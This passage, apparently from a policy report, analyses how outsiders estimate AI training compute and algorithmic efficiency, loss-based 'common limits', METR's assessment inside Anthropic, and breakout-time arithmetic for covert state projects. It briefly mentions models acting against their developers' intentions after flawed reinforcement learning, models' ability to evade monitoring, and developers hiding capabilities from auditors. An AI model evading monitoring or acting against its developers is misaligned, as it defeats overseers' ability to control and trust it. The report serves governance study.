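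Anthropic also did not publish its counting rules. McCandlish clarified that the totals include post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. How to count other models that contributed to the training is a harder question. Epoch AI gives the example of a large model that generates training data for a smaller one, and asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that trained the larger one. Suppose a developer spends 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP on a large model and 8 × 10²⁵ on a small one that learns from its outputs. The small model's total is below 10²⁶ if the developer counts only the small model's run, but 3.8 × 10²⁶ if the developer counts both.

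A similar problem arises when a company continues training an old model instead of starting a new one. Epoch AI counts the original model's compute in its database, but nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Anthropic counts it too.

### How outsiders made their estimates

For an open model such as DeepSeek-V3, analysts can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of active weights by the reported number of tokens. Anthropic publishes neither figure for Claude, so analysts had to base their estimates on hardware, benchmark scores, or prices and speed.

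In the benchmark method, Epoch AI plots benchmark scores against compute for models whose compute is public, fits a curve for each benchmark, and reads off the compute that would normally produce the closed model's scores. For the leading models of 2024, Epoch used only comparison models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. The method assumes that the closed model is about as efficient as the comparison models, so if it is four times as efficient, the estimate is four times too high.

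The hardware method applies the formula for training compute, using Epoch AI's figure of 30 to 50% utilisation for large runs. Anthropic does not say how many chips it used for each run, and its total spending is a poor substitute. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. A $140 million run would be about 1.4% of that quarter's total. The rest could have paid for customers' queries, experiments or several more runs.

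Outsiders had overestimated Claude's compute before. In March 2025 Anthropic contacted Ethan Mollick, who had written about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to say that it was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $2 per chip-hour, $30 million buys about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s. But Anthropic also said that future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison, 2025). Outsiders who believed this had a good reason to raise their estimates for later models.

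### Nesov's estimate for Opus 4.x

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, had published one of the more detailed estimates, which put the initial training of the Opus 4.x models at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Nesov began with the cluster. In late 2024, Anthropic might have had chips equivalent to 50,000 H100s available for one run. If they trained in 8-bit numbers for three months at 40% utilisation, they would have performed

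50,000 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The size of the model followed from the size of the run. Nesov took about 120 tokens of text per active weight to be the best ratio for a model of this type. With 650 billion active weights, that makes 78 trillion tokens, and the usual formula gives

6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Nesov then checked this size against the price. Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens for the later Opus 4 models. Processing an input token takes about two operations per active weight, so a million tokens take 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. Nesov assumed that Anthropic served the model on Amazon's Trainium2 chips at 60% utilisation, for $1.23 per chip-hour, which puts the cost of a million input tokens at about $0.57. After allowing for the more expensive output tokens, Nesov calculated a profit margin of 83 to 84%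 for Opus 4.8. An industry analysis had put the margin at over 80%, so the price seemed to support the size estimate.

Serving speed is another clue to a model's size, because a chip has to read the model's weights from memory to generate text, and a larger model takes longer to read on the same hardware. Opus 4.5 was faster than Opus 4.0 and cost a third as much. One forum user concluded that it was a much smaller model. Nesov thought it was probably the same size and that Anthropic had moved it to newer Amazon servers. Either explanation could account for the speed and price.

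### Where a fourfold error could hide

After the disclosure, Nesov revised the estimate in a comment on backslashN's post. Under the new assumptions, the training compute for Opus 4.x is below 10²⁶. The totals in the table still assume 90 days of training at 40% utilisation.

| Assumption | Before | After | Effect on training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips (in H100s) | 50,000 | 25,000 | 2× lower |
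| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit | 2× lower |
| **Total from hardware** | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 4× lower |
| Active weights | 650 billion | 450 billion | 2.1× lower |
| Tokens per active weight | 120 | 60 | 2× lower |
| **Total from model size** | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 × 10²⁵ | 4.2× lower |

The number of weights has a squared effect because a smaller model also needs less text at a given ratio of text to weights. Each change is plausible on its own, since companies train in both number formats, researchers disagree about the best ratio, and nobody outside Anthropic knew whether a run had used 25,000 chips or 50,000.

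The price did not expose the mistake because inferring a model's size from its price requires an assumption about utilisation. Nesov now guesses that Anthropic's utilisation when serving customers is around 40%. At that rate, a million input tokens cost about $0.59 on a model with 450 billion active weights, compared with $0.57 for the larger model at 60%. A customer who sees only the $5 price cannot tell a large model served efficiently from a smaller one served less efficiently.

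Training utilisation could not have caused the whole error, since varying it across the usual range of 30 to 50% changes the estimate by a factor of only 1.7. But errors in the same direction multiply, so three assumptions that are each 50% too high make the result 3.4 times the true value.

Nesov's revised figure of 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Opus 4.x is also a guess. Nesov chose the new assumptions knowing that the answer should probably fall below 10²⁶, so the figure is not evidence of how much compute the model actually took. It does show that small changes to the assumptions, consistent with everything a customer could observe, are enough to cut the old estimate by a factor of four.

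### What follows for efficiency

Anyone could test the Claude models, so outsiders had a reasonable idea of how capable they were. If outsiders overestimated the training compute by a factor of four, they underestimated Anthropic's training efficiency by the same factor.

If Opus 4.x was trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, Nesov's original figure was at least three times too high. Nesov thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are probably below that limit, but Anthropic has not confirmed it, and the disclosure does not establish a factor of four for any particular model. The error could be more than threefold, since Nesov's figure covered only the initial training and Anthropic's limit includes post-training.

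The disclosure alone does not show that Anthropic's efficiency was rising faster than outsiders thought. If they had overestimated every Claude model's training compute by the same factor, they would have underestimated Anthropic's efficiency but still judged its rate of improvement correctly. They would have underestimated that rate only if their error grew from one model to the next. One participant in the LessWrong discussion concluded both that frontier models need less compute than people had thought and that better algorithms are easier to find. The upper limit supports the first conclusion. The second depends mostly on Kaplan's account of where the gains came from, and Anthropic published no breakdown that would let outsiders check it.

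According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors but concedes that the company, like any other outsider, cannot see their training data. Anthropic also benefits from looking efficient, so the claim deserves some caution.

Under a treaty, an error like this could lead to a false accusation. Suppose a state's model performs as well as Opus 4.x, and the state declares that it trained the model for 90 days on 25,000 H100s in 16-bit precision. An analyst using Nesov's original assumptions would expect 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the declared run would account for only a quarter of that. After the arguments over smuggled chips and DeepSeek, the analyst might well accuse the state of hiding the rest, even though the declaration was true and the state's training methods were better than expected.

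Treaty inspectors could remove most of the error in a forum writer's hardware estimate if they could verify the chips, running time and number format for a particular run. A national chip count would not be enough, because it does not show which chips trained which model. Anthropic's training compute is also about as easy to estimate from outside as any developer's, because the company sells its model publicly, publishes its prices and has had a good deal reported about its finances, while a covert project would provide none of this information.

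### Legal thresholds at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP

Two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Lawmakers chose a compute threshold because developers can calculate a model's training compute before anyone has tested the model. But most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below the threshold, including some that were the best available at the time.

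Anthropic had supported SB 53 and described 10²⁶ as a starting point. Anthropic (2026) proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in its June 2026 framework for regulating advanced AI. The obligations would apply only to developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers and considers that reasonable. This makes the disclosure somewhat easier to believe, since a company trying to escape regulation would be unlikely to campaign for rules that cover more of its own models. McCandlish also argued that, because of the 10²⁶ threshold, regulation did not cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

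A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 3,250 H100s for 90 days and costs roughly $14 million at $2 per chip-hour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would probably be above a threshold set at that level. DeepSeek-V3 would be below it, because its reported pretraining used 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the threshold.

Lowering the threshold works only for a limited time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a tenfold cut lasts about two years before developers can train equally capable models below the new line. At tenfold a year it lasts one year, and at sixtyfold, the highest published estimate, about seven months. Under Anthropic's framework, a government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. At a tenfold rate, an agency reviewing annually would have to cut the threshold tenfold each time to keep covering the same capability.

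Repeated cuts would eventually catch many small and harmless models, which the tests for revenue and spending help exclude. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the proposal, restricts the rules to large companies in the same way. These tests work in domestic law because a tax authority can examine a company's accounts, but they would not work against a covert state project, which has no customers and a secret budget.

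The framework suggests that a threshold based on capability might make sense if dangerous models come to need less compute. Such a threshold would avoid the efficiency problem, but regulators could apply it only after someone had trained and tested the model. The framework would also forbid independent evaluators from disclosing a model's architecture, cost or size, so the public would still lack the figures needed to calculate efficiency, even if the evaluators had seen them.

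### Why compute still matters

Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and the final training run is a small part of the total. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took 9.6% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese developers.

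A cap on the compute used in a single training run would not restrict most of this activity. A limit on a state's total chips would, but it would do less to stop a state that already has the methods and needs only the final run.

The word "most" in the disclosure also allows for large exceptions. In the same discussion, Nesov argues that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large model, whose training it has delayed until January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Before the disclosure, Nesov expected a frontier model of 2027 to take 6 × 10²⁷. If the new guess is right, Anthropic still sees a benefit in much larger runs.

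The forum post that prompted Nesov's comment called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, including Plan A, a proposal that would make algorithmic advances public. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and methods discovered since then are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP, and matching the later Fable 5.2 would take more. That would rule out a project with a few hundred chips, but not one with tens of thousands. Koopmanschap and Barten thought a determined state might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100e would need almost ten months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, and 100,000 would need about a month.

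## What access inside a laboratory reveals

Anyone with access to Anthropic's records could have looked up the figures about Claude that outsiders had to guess. Two events in late 2026 give some idea of how well such a person could measure efficiency. OpenAI and Anthropic each published their pretraining losses, which laboratories normally keep secret, and Anthropic let a small team of outside evaluators study its internal data for eleven weeks.

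### From loss to efficiency

In pretraining, a model learns to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To measure the loss, researchers take text that the model did not train on and average this quantity over all the tokens:

**loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)**

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 40% would have a loss of 0.92. At 50%, the loss would be 0.69. Many researchers instead quote perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" and loss are the same number. Kaplan points out that reinforcement learning does not affect the loss, because researchers measure it on the raw model before that stage.

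As long as a developer keeps the same methods, loss falls along a smooth curve as compute rises. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from smaller runs in this way, as it described in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). An inspector who had the curve for a reference method could find where another developer's model lies on it:

**pretraining efficiency = compute the reference method would need for the same loss ÷ compute the developer used**

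Suppose the reference method reaches a loss of 0.90 with 10²⁵ FLOP, and each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.05. The reference method would then need 10²⁶ FLOP to reach a loss of 0.85. If a developer reached that loss with only 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, its pretraining was 2.5 times as efficient as the reference method. With this curve, even a 0.01 error in the loss changes the efficiency estimate by a factor of about 1.6.

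Calculating training efficiency requires both the loss and the training compute, since a lower loss can come from a better method or a larger run. OpenAI kept GPT-4's training compute secret. Anthropic published its loss curve without the compute total for any named model, so outsiders still cannot calculate its training efficiency.

Inspectors might not need to use loss at all. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple power law links the training budget directly to accuracy on several popular benchmarks. However, the law holds for a fixed ratio of training text to model weights. Developers choose different ratios, and outsiders had to guess Claude's.

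### OpenAI's figures and the proposed limits

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released loss figures for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that later techniques mostly make use of that intelligence. If he is right, progress in prediction would be the best thing to track.

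GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*. Below 0.80, models became far better at hacking and advanced mathematics, and at about 0.76 they began to solve long-standing mathematical problems one after another. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

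OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. They calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the older rate and under five months at the newer one.

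Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, defined by loss and other measurements, and not cross one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's example of a suitable milestone, a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning.

Pachocki also conceded that loss has several weaknesses as a measure. Companies measure it on different data, it does not correspond to any practical task, and it misses progress made after pretraining. Nobody knows the lowest loss a model can reach, and close to that limit a tiny fall in loss might bring a large gain in ability.

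Loss does not capture progress made after pretraining, which can be very large. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 with a similar loss. OpenAI's gains in between came almost entirely from post-training and from the shift to models that reason at length before answering. An inspector who tracked only loss would have concluded that OpenAI had made little progress.

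### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered for Anthropic on 4 December with a loss curve going back to the first Claude model in 2023. The curve includes three models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic had not released. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, as 机器之心 pointed out. Outsiders who tested Fable 5.2 that month were measuring a noticeably weaker model than Anthropic already had.

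Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has three objections to using it as the basis for a limit. One is the omission of reinforcement learning. The scores below are on Anthropic's internal capability index, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists them:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
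| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable. The formula for pretraining efficiency would fail in the same way. If GPT-4o and o1 used the same pretraining compute, the formula would give their developer's methods the same score, even though the finished models were 15.5 points apart.

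*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much recent progress does not show up in a model's loss. Ivanov measured the loss of the raw versions of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and compared it with each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress would continue under a cap on loss. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for closed models. Under a cap, developers would presumably put more effort into post-training, which could raise that share.

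Kaplan also objects that developers could make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he thinks they would give up almost nothing by doing this. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model's loss is infinite because it gives Z a probability of zero and −ln(0) is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick easily, but a developer might instead use an unusual training objective, or data that worsens the loss in a way that is hard to undo. It may not be clear which of these changes count as cheating. Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and datasets, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities its developer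 had hidden.

The remaining objection is that if a limit covers only pretraining, developers will do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers likelier than pretraining to produce a model that acts against its developers' intentions. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which set tasks and score the results. Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

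Developers could also spend the waiting time improving their training methods, which *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) lists as another drawback. Larsen and colleagues support Pachocki's proposal, but would like it much better if it also limited progress in algorithms. They worry that unused improvements would pile up, and that somebody might steal them or a company that decided to break the limit could apply them all at once. Under a treaty, every model an inspector sees could be within the limit while the state's best unused method gets further ahead of those models.

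Kaplan suggests tracking three things besides loss: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The capability score is the most useful of these for estimating efficiency, because comparing it with total training compute accounts for post-training, which loss cannot do.

### Whether the curves are comparable

Readers cannot tell which company is ahead by comparing the two companies' loss curves, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

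The units differ because each company has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Anthropic's tokenizer cuts words into more pieces than OpenAI's, and smaller pieces are easier to predict. Suppose two models predict a text of 1,000 words equally well, with a total loss of 1,040. If one model's tokenizer cuts the text into 1,300 tokens and the other's into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.65. On the reference curve from the earlier example, that gap of 0.15 would look like a thousandfold difference in compute.

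The remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of words or characters instead. In reply to Davidmanheim's objection, OpenAI employees said that such an adjustment is not hard, and Ivanov made one for all 19 models.

A different number of tokens per word rescales a curve's slope along with its height. So if the units differ, the position oaoage attributes to Kaplan, that the slopes are comparable even though the heights are not, is not quite right. The sevenfold acceleration at OpenAI is safer because it compares the company with itself, and the units cancel if they stay the same. But OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz was unsure whether the curve corrects for this.

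The choice of test text may also distort the result. Toby Ord suspected that OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact, because newer models train on more code and OpenAI tests them on code. Ivanov's results make this less worrying, since losses on code, web pages and miscellaneous text led to nearly the same conclusion, but OpenAI admits that its sample is small.

Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily create a shared test for all the leading companies. Running it would be harder, because companies sell the finished model and keep the raw one. Each company would have to run the test itself or give someone else access to the raw model. Someone would also have to confirm that the tested model was the one the company went on to develop.

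### METR at Anthropic

METR's staff had much broader access to Anthropic than someone reading a loss curve. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, or about half a year's work for one person. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

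The evaluators also saw employee surveys and test results for unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the models themselves.

They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Little of the data links the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

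Since October 2025, scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

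Anthropic's insiders were not much more certain. In a public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

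Access clearly helped METR assess Anthropic's claims about the risks of automated research. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on these risks (METR, 2026). It agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". By November, METR could check Anthropic's claims against internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the mid-July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

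Outsiders can detect a change in the pace of AI progress without access to a laboratory. Epoch AI used only public benchmarks to find that the best scores on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. Outsiders can learn much less about the reasons for such a change, and METR could tell the public only part of what it had learned about those reasons.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold secrets that might help its competitors move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the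 secret. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so full publication might not have settled the matter.

### The dispute over causes

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. It guesses that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

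Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. The calculation assumes that the newer code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with it. Doubling research output also would not necessarily make models improve twice as fast.

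In a reply to the assessment, Tadepalli argues that research compute explains more of the speed-up than METR allowed. Research compute is the computing power a laboratory uses for experiments to develop its methods. It can grow quickly while the final training runs, which use a small share of the total compute, stay the same size. Ruling out training compute as the cause therefore leaves a large part of a laboratory's chips unexamined.

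The two explanations are also hard to separate. AI agents run experiments, so a company that uses more agents will probably use more research compute in the same months. An evaluator would need periods when agent use or compute grew without the other, or teams that had plenty of agents but few chips. Outsiders cannot attempt this because so much of the evidence is redacted.

The usefulness of a chip count depends partly on whether experiments or AI assistance matter more for improving training methods. If experiments are the bottleneck, a limit on a state's total chips also slows improvements to its methods, and a small covert project will fall behind. If AI assistance matters more, a covert project with a copy of a strong model might keep improving its methods with relatively few chips, though it would still need some to run the AI agents.

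### Why a rate does not give a level

A government estimating breakout time needs to know how much capability a rival can get from its chips today. METR's estimate instead measures how much faster Anthropic's models are improving than they used to. If states A and B from the earlier example both began improving twice as fast, evaluators in each would report a factor of 2, even though B would still be three times as efficient as A.

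METR's staff may well have been able to estimate the level too, because they saw benchmark results and training compute. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspects that the unredacted report contains Anthropic's loss figures, though he has no inside information. If Calvin is right, METR had both loss and training compute, the two numbers in the formula for pretraining efficiency.

The rate is still useful, because it determines how quickly a measured level goes out of date. Epoch AI's 2025 study gives a way to convert METR's figure into efficiency. In that study, the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, of which better methods contributed 0.30 and extra compute the other 0.25. If compute's contribution stayed the same, as METR's view of training compute suggests, better methods would have to account for all of the acceleration:

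| Capability growth compared with before | Gain per year | Part due to methods | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.55 | 0.30 | 6× |
| 1.3 times as fast | 0.72 | 0.46 | 16× |
| 1.9 times as fast | 1.05 | 0.79 | 110× |
| 3 times as fast | 1.65 | 1.40 | 4,000× |

These figures are only an illustration, because they apply a conversion from Meta's older models to an index that Anthropic built for itself, and the last row is hard to believe. But they show that growth rates that sound fairly similar can imply very different gains in efficiency. At a rate of 6 times a year, Anthropic's methods would have become about 1.5 times as efficient while METR was there. At 110 times a year, they would have become almost 3 times as efficient, and an inspector's estimate from the first day would have been badly out of date by the last day.

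### What a rival's inspectors could expect

Anthropic invited METR in and controlled what it could publish. METR's staff could read sensitive material because Anthropic trusted them not to pass it on. A rival state's inspectors report to their own government. The inspected state wants to keep its methods from that government, so it would have to remove the sensitive evidence before the inspectors saw it, and they would then know about as much as METR's readers do.

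The familiar conflict between transparency and security is unusually sharp here. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence to protect itself from commercial competitors, and a government would probably withhold at least as much from a military rival.

The inspectors would also have to check whether the records were genuine. Internal records are good evidence when a company keeps them for its own use and has little reason to falsify them. A state that expected inspections could prepare a false set. Inspectors could compare the compute logs with the number of chips and the electricity bills, but no physical record would show whether a benchmark score came from the state's best model. Interviews would be less useful too, since researchers on a secret project might go to prison for answering frankly.

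Asking for a model's loss is more promising. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures while acknowledging that they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Anthropic followed twelve days later. Neither company published the methods behind its curve, which suggests that a developer may be willing to reveal its loss while keeping its methods secret. Inspectors could bring fresh text to a facility that both sides trust, have the state run its raw model on that text, and leave with only the loss figure. If they had also verified the compute used to pretrain the model, they could estimate pretraining efficiency without reading any code. They would still miss post-training and any better method that the state held back.

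Alternatively, both governments could accept a neutral team that would have access like METR's, see the evidence and report only its conclusions. The rival government would then be in the same position as METR's public readers, who, Brinsa complains, got the verdict without the evidence. It would also have to act on estimates with ranges as wide as METR's, which were wide even though METR had eleven weeks and a cooperative company.

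## How hidden efficiency widens an estimate of breakout time

A government that suspects a covert project has to turn what it knows about the project's chips and methods into a number of days. For Iran, analysts divided the work needed for one bomb by the output of the centrifuges. A similar sum gives the time for one training run:

**T = C / (N × p × u × E)**

C is the compute that the prohibited model would need with the reference methods. N is the number of hidden chips, p is the rated speed of each and u is their utilisation, so together they perform N × p × u operations per second. E is the state's algorithmic efficiency relative to the reference methods.

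### The time for one prohibited run

Suppose C is 10²⁷ FLOP, and a state has hidden 100,000 chips rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which it runs at 40% utilisation. If its methods match the reference methods, E is 1 and

T = 10²⁷ / (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 1) = 25 million seconds ≈ 289 days.

The run takes 96 days if the state's methods are three times as efficient, and 868 days if they are a third as efficient.

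These inputs are illustrative, but each has some basis in the evidence. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, set their hard cap at 10²⁷ FLOP. The same hidden chips would pass a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP in under three days and the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours, so the length of the run matters most under the 10²⁷ cap.

The 100,000 chips are the top of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal. As a rough ceiling, they also use the million or so chips that may be untraceable. A state that had hidden all of those could finish the run in 29 days. It would not need to put them in one building, because developers are learning to spread a training run over many sites. *The Closing Window* lists this as one of the main ways to train a dangerous model on clusters that are each too small to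 monitor.

The chip speed is the H100's 16-bit rating, rounded up slightly, and 40% is the middle of the usual 30 to 50% range for utilisation. An efficiency range of a factor of 3 in either direction is moderate compared with the cases discussed so far. Nesov's estimate of the compute behind Opus 4.x was probably at least three times too high, and GPT-5 came out about 12 times as efficient as Grok 4.

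### Combining the errors

An analyst who knows N within a factor of 1.5 thinks the state has between 67,000 and 150,000 hidden chips. Knowing u within a factor of 1.3 puts utilisation between 31 and 52%. The inputs multiply each other, so their errors add up on a logarithmic scale. If each factor marks a 90% range, the errors are independent and their logarithms follow a bell curve, the combined factor f is given by

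**(ln f)² = (ln 1.5)² + (ln 1.3)² + (ln 3)²**

where the last term is the error in efficiency. The table shows what happens as the analyst learns some of the inputs exactly.

| What the analyst knows exactly | Combined factor | Range for T |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.6 | 178–468 days |
| Nothing | 3.3 | 87–960 days |
| Number of chips | 3.1 | 94–895 days |
| Number of chips and utilisation | 3.0 | 96–868 days |

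Even perfect knowledge of the chips would barely narrow the range of estimated breakout times. The errors combine by adding the squares of their logarithms, which gives the largest error most of the weight. Here, the error in efficiency accounts for 84% of that sum.

Suppose the other parties need 180 days to detect a violation and respond. If they know the state's training efficiency, there is about a 5% chance that the training run finishes before they can respond. If they know the efficiency only within a factor of 3, the chance is about 26%, and an exact chip count lowers it only to 24%. To bring it back to 5%, they would have to be confident that the state had hidden no more than about 48,000 chips, instead of 100,000, with the same margin of error.

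The chip count looks this unimportant partly because a factor of 1.5 is a small error for a count of hidden chips. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling into China is uncertain by a factor of about 2.3 or 2.4 each way. With an error of that size, the combined error in T is a factor of 4.1, which a perfect count would reduce to 3.1. Koopmanschap and Barten's range of 10,000 to 100,000 hidden H100e is wider still, at a factor of 3.2 on either side of 32,000, which makes the chip count as uncertain as the methods. Work on finding hidden chips therefore improves the estimate of breakout time a great deal at first, but hardly at all once the error is down to a factor of about 1.5.

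### How quickly the estimate goes out of date

Now suppose a joint test measured the state's efficiency perfectly on the day the treaty took effect, and found it equal to the reference. The state's methods then keep improving, and nobody measures them again. The next table gives T for the same 100,000 chips at two of the published rates of progress.

| Time since the test | T at threefold a year | T at sixfold a year | Ratio |
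|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 289 days | 289 days | 1 |
| 6 months | 167 days | 118 days | 1.4 |
| 1 year | 96 days | 48 days | 2 |
| 2 years | 32 days | 8 days | 4 |
| 3 years | 11 days | 1.3 days | 8 |

After two years the two estimates differ fourfold, although both analysts began with the same perfect measurement. In practice they would differ by more. Outsiders might not be able to distinguish a state that had actually stopped its research, and would still need 289 days, from one that needed eight days.

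Progress also makes breakout possible at smaller sites, which are harder to find. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would take 79 years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP. After about four years of threefold annual progress, or two and a half years of sixfold progress, the same cluster could train an equally capable model within a year.

A state with few hidden chips might finish training sooner if it first leaves them switched off. With 10,000 chips, a run that starts today takes 7.9 years. If training efficiency triples every year and the state can obtain the new methods, it would finish soonest by waiting about two years and then training for 11 months, a total of 2.9 years. An inspector who found no activity at a suspected site therefore could not conclude that the state had given up. The best time to start depends on the rate of progress, which the state may know better than the inspector.

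*The Closing Window*, by Barnett of MIRI, classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Losing track of existing chips is difficult to reverse, but less so, because a government can search for the chips and seize them, while it cannot make a state's researchers forget a training method.

### What the formula leaves out

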